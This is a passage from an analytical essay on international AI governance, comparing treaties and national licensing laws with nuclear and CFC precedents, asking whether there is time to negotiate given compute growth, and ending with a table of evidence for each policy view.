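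China's broken promises on missile exports support the warning about cheating. But the missile regime still slowed some weapons programmes, so an agreement can be useful even if some states evade it. The essay's claim that safety agreements will "never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol, and by Leicht's account Iran mostly kept to its nuclear deal.

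The worry about losing the American lead is a stronger objection to a national licensing law than to a treaty, because only the treaty could slow foreign competitors as well. McBride and Thierer could consistently oppose both. But if Congress passed a licensing law anyway, their concern about competition would be a reason to seek a treaty, provided that governments could check compliance.

### What the nuclear comparison can and cannot do

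*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many of them point out large differences between the two. AI is software, so unlike uranium, it can be published. It also changes quickly, and private companies dominate its development. Governments have no shared view of its danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

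These differences are reasons not to copy the IAEA, which has had trouble enforcing its rules even though nuclear material is easier to track than software. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one work Hatz reviewed, it did so for fear that the plan would make American dominance permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible, according to the same work, only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

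Belfield's plan could meet the same objection. Besides the chip agreement, he proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, and he leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. China might see this as a way to keep it behind, so the nuclear analogy is more useful for identifying this risk in Belfield's plan than as a model for it.

### Is there enough time?

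Nine years passed between the American ban on CFC sprays and the Montreal Protocol. Belfield says that GPT-4, released in 2023, used 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and that another increase of that size is possible by 2030. At that rate, computation would grow about 3.7 times a year, or about 140,000 times over nine years. A fixed computation threshold that covered only the most advanced models at first would cover ordinary models long before the nine years were over.

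International agreements can take much less than nine years. The tanker rules took two years, the first Chernobyl treaties five months, and the informal understanding on chipmaking equipment less than four months. In each case, governments dealt with a narrow subject and either used an existing body or needed only a few countries. Speed is therefore an argument for small agreements that governments can update easily. Some researchers want to revise compute thresholds every couple of months, which is faster than even the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure was designed to work.

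Speed is also a problem for those who would wait for a crisis before seeking international agreement. After Chernobyl, the damaged reactor stayed where it was while diplomats negotiated, but nobody can recall a dangerous AI model once people have copied it. A crisis would have to be serious enough to change governments' minds but limited enough to leave them time to act, and nobody knows how likely that is. Leicht also warns that leaders bargaining in a hurry can make lasting mistakes, as they did at Versailles in 1919. Preparing draft treaties takes little effort, but relying on a crisis to get them adopted is risky.

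### Do early national rules help or get in the way?

The history of nuclear safety supports Belfield's hope that national rules will converge, but the CFC talks of the early 1980s support Trager's fear that they will not.

National rules seem to cause more trouble when they commit companies to a particular, expensive way of complying. The reporting duties in most current AI laws would be fairly easy to combine. Licensing rules could be harder to combine, because if two countries require different tests before release, each may want the other to adopt its own. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting regulators accept equivalent foreign tests from the start.

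### What would favour each view

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| National rules first | Congress passes a licensing law, and American developers ask for the same rule abroad | Developers get the law repealed or weakened instead |
| National and international rules together | Several countries agree on one standard and restrict trade with countries that do not meet it | Members keep buying from uncertified countries |
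| Negotiate now | The United States and China accept a limit that neither has in its own law | Talks keep producing only warning channels and statements |
| Prepare and wait | After a serious incident, governments quickly adopt a binding text drafted beforehand | An incident leads only to blame, or spreads too fast for governments to respond |
| No binding treaty | A country secretly breaks an AI agreement and gains a large lead | Inspectors catch violations early enough for other countries to respond |
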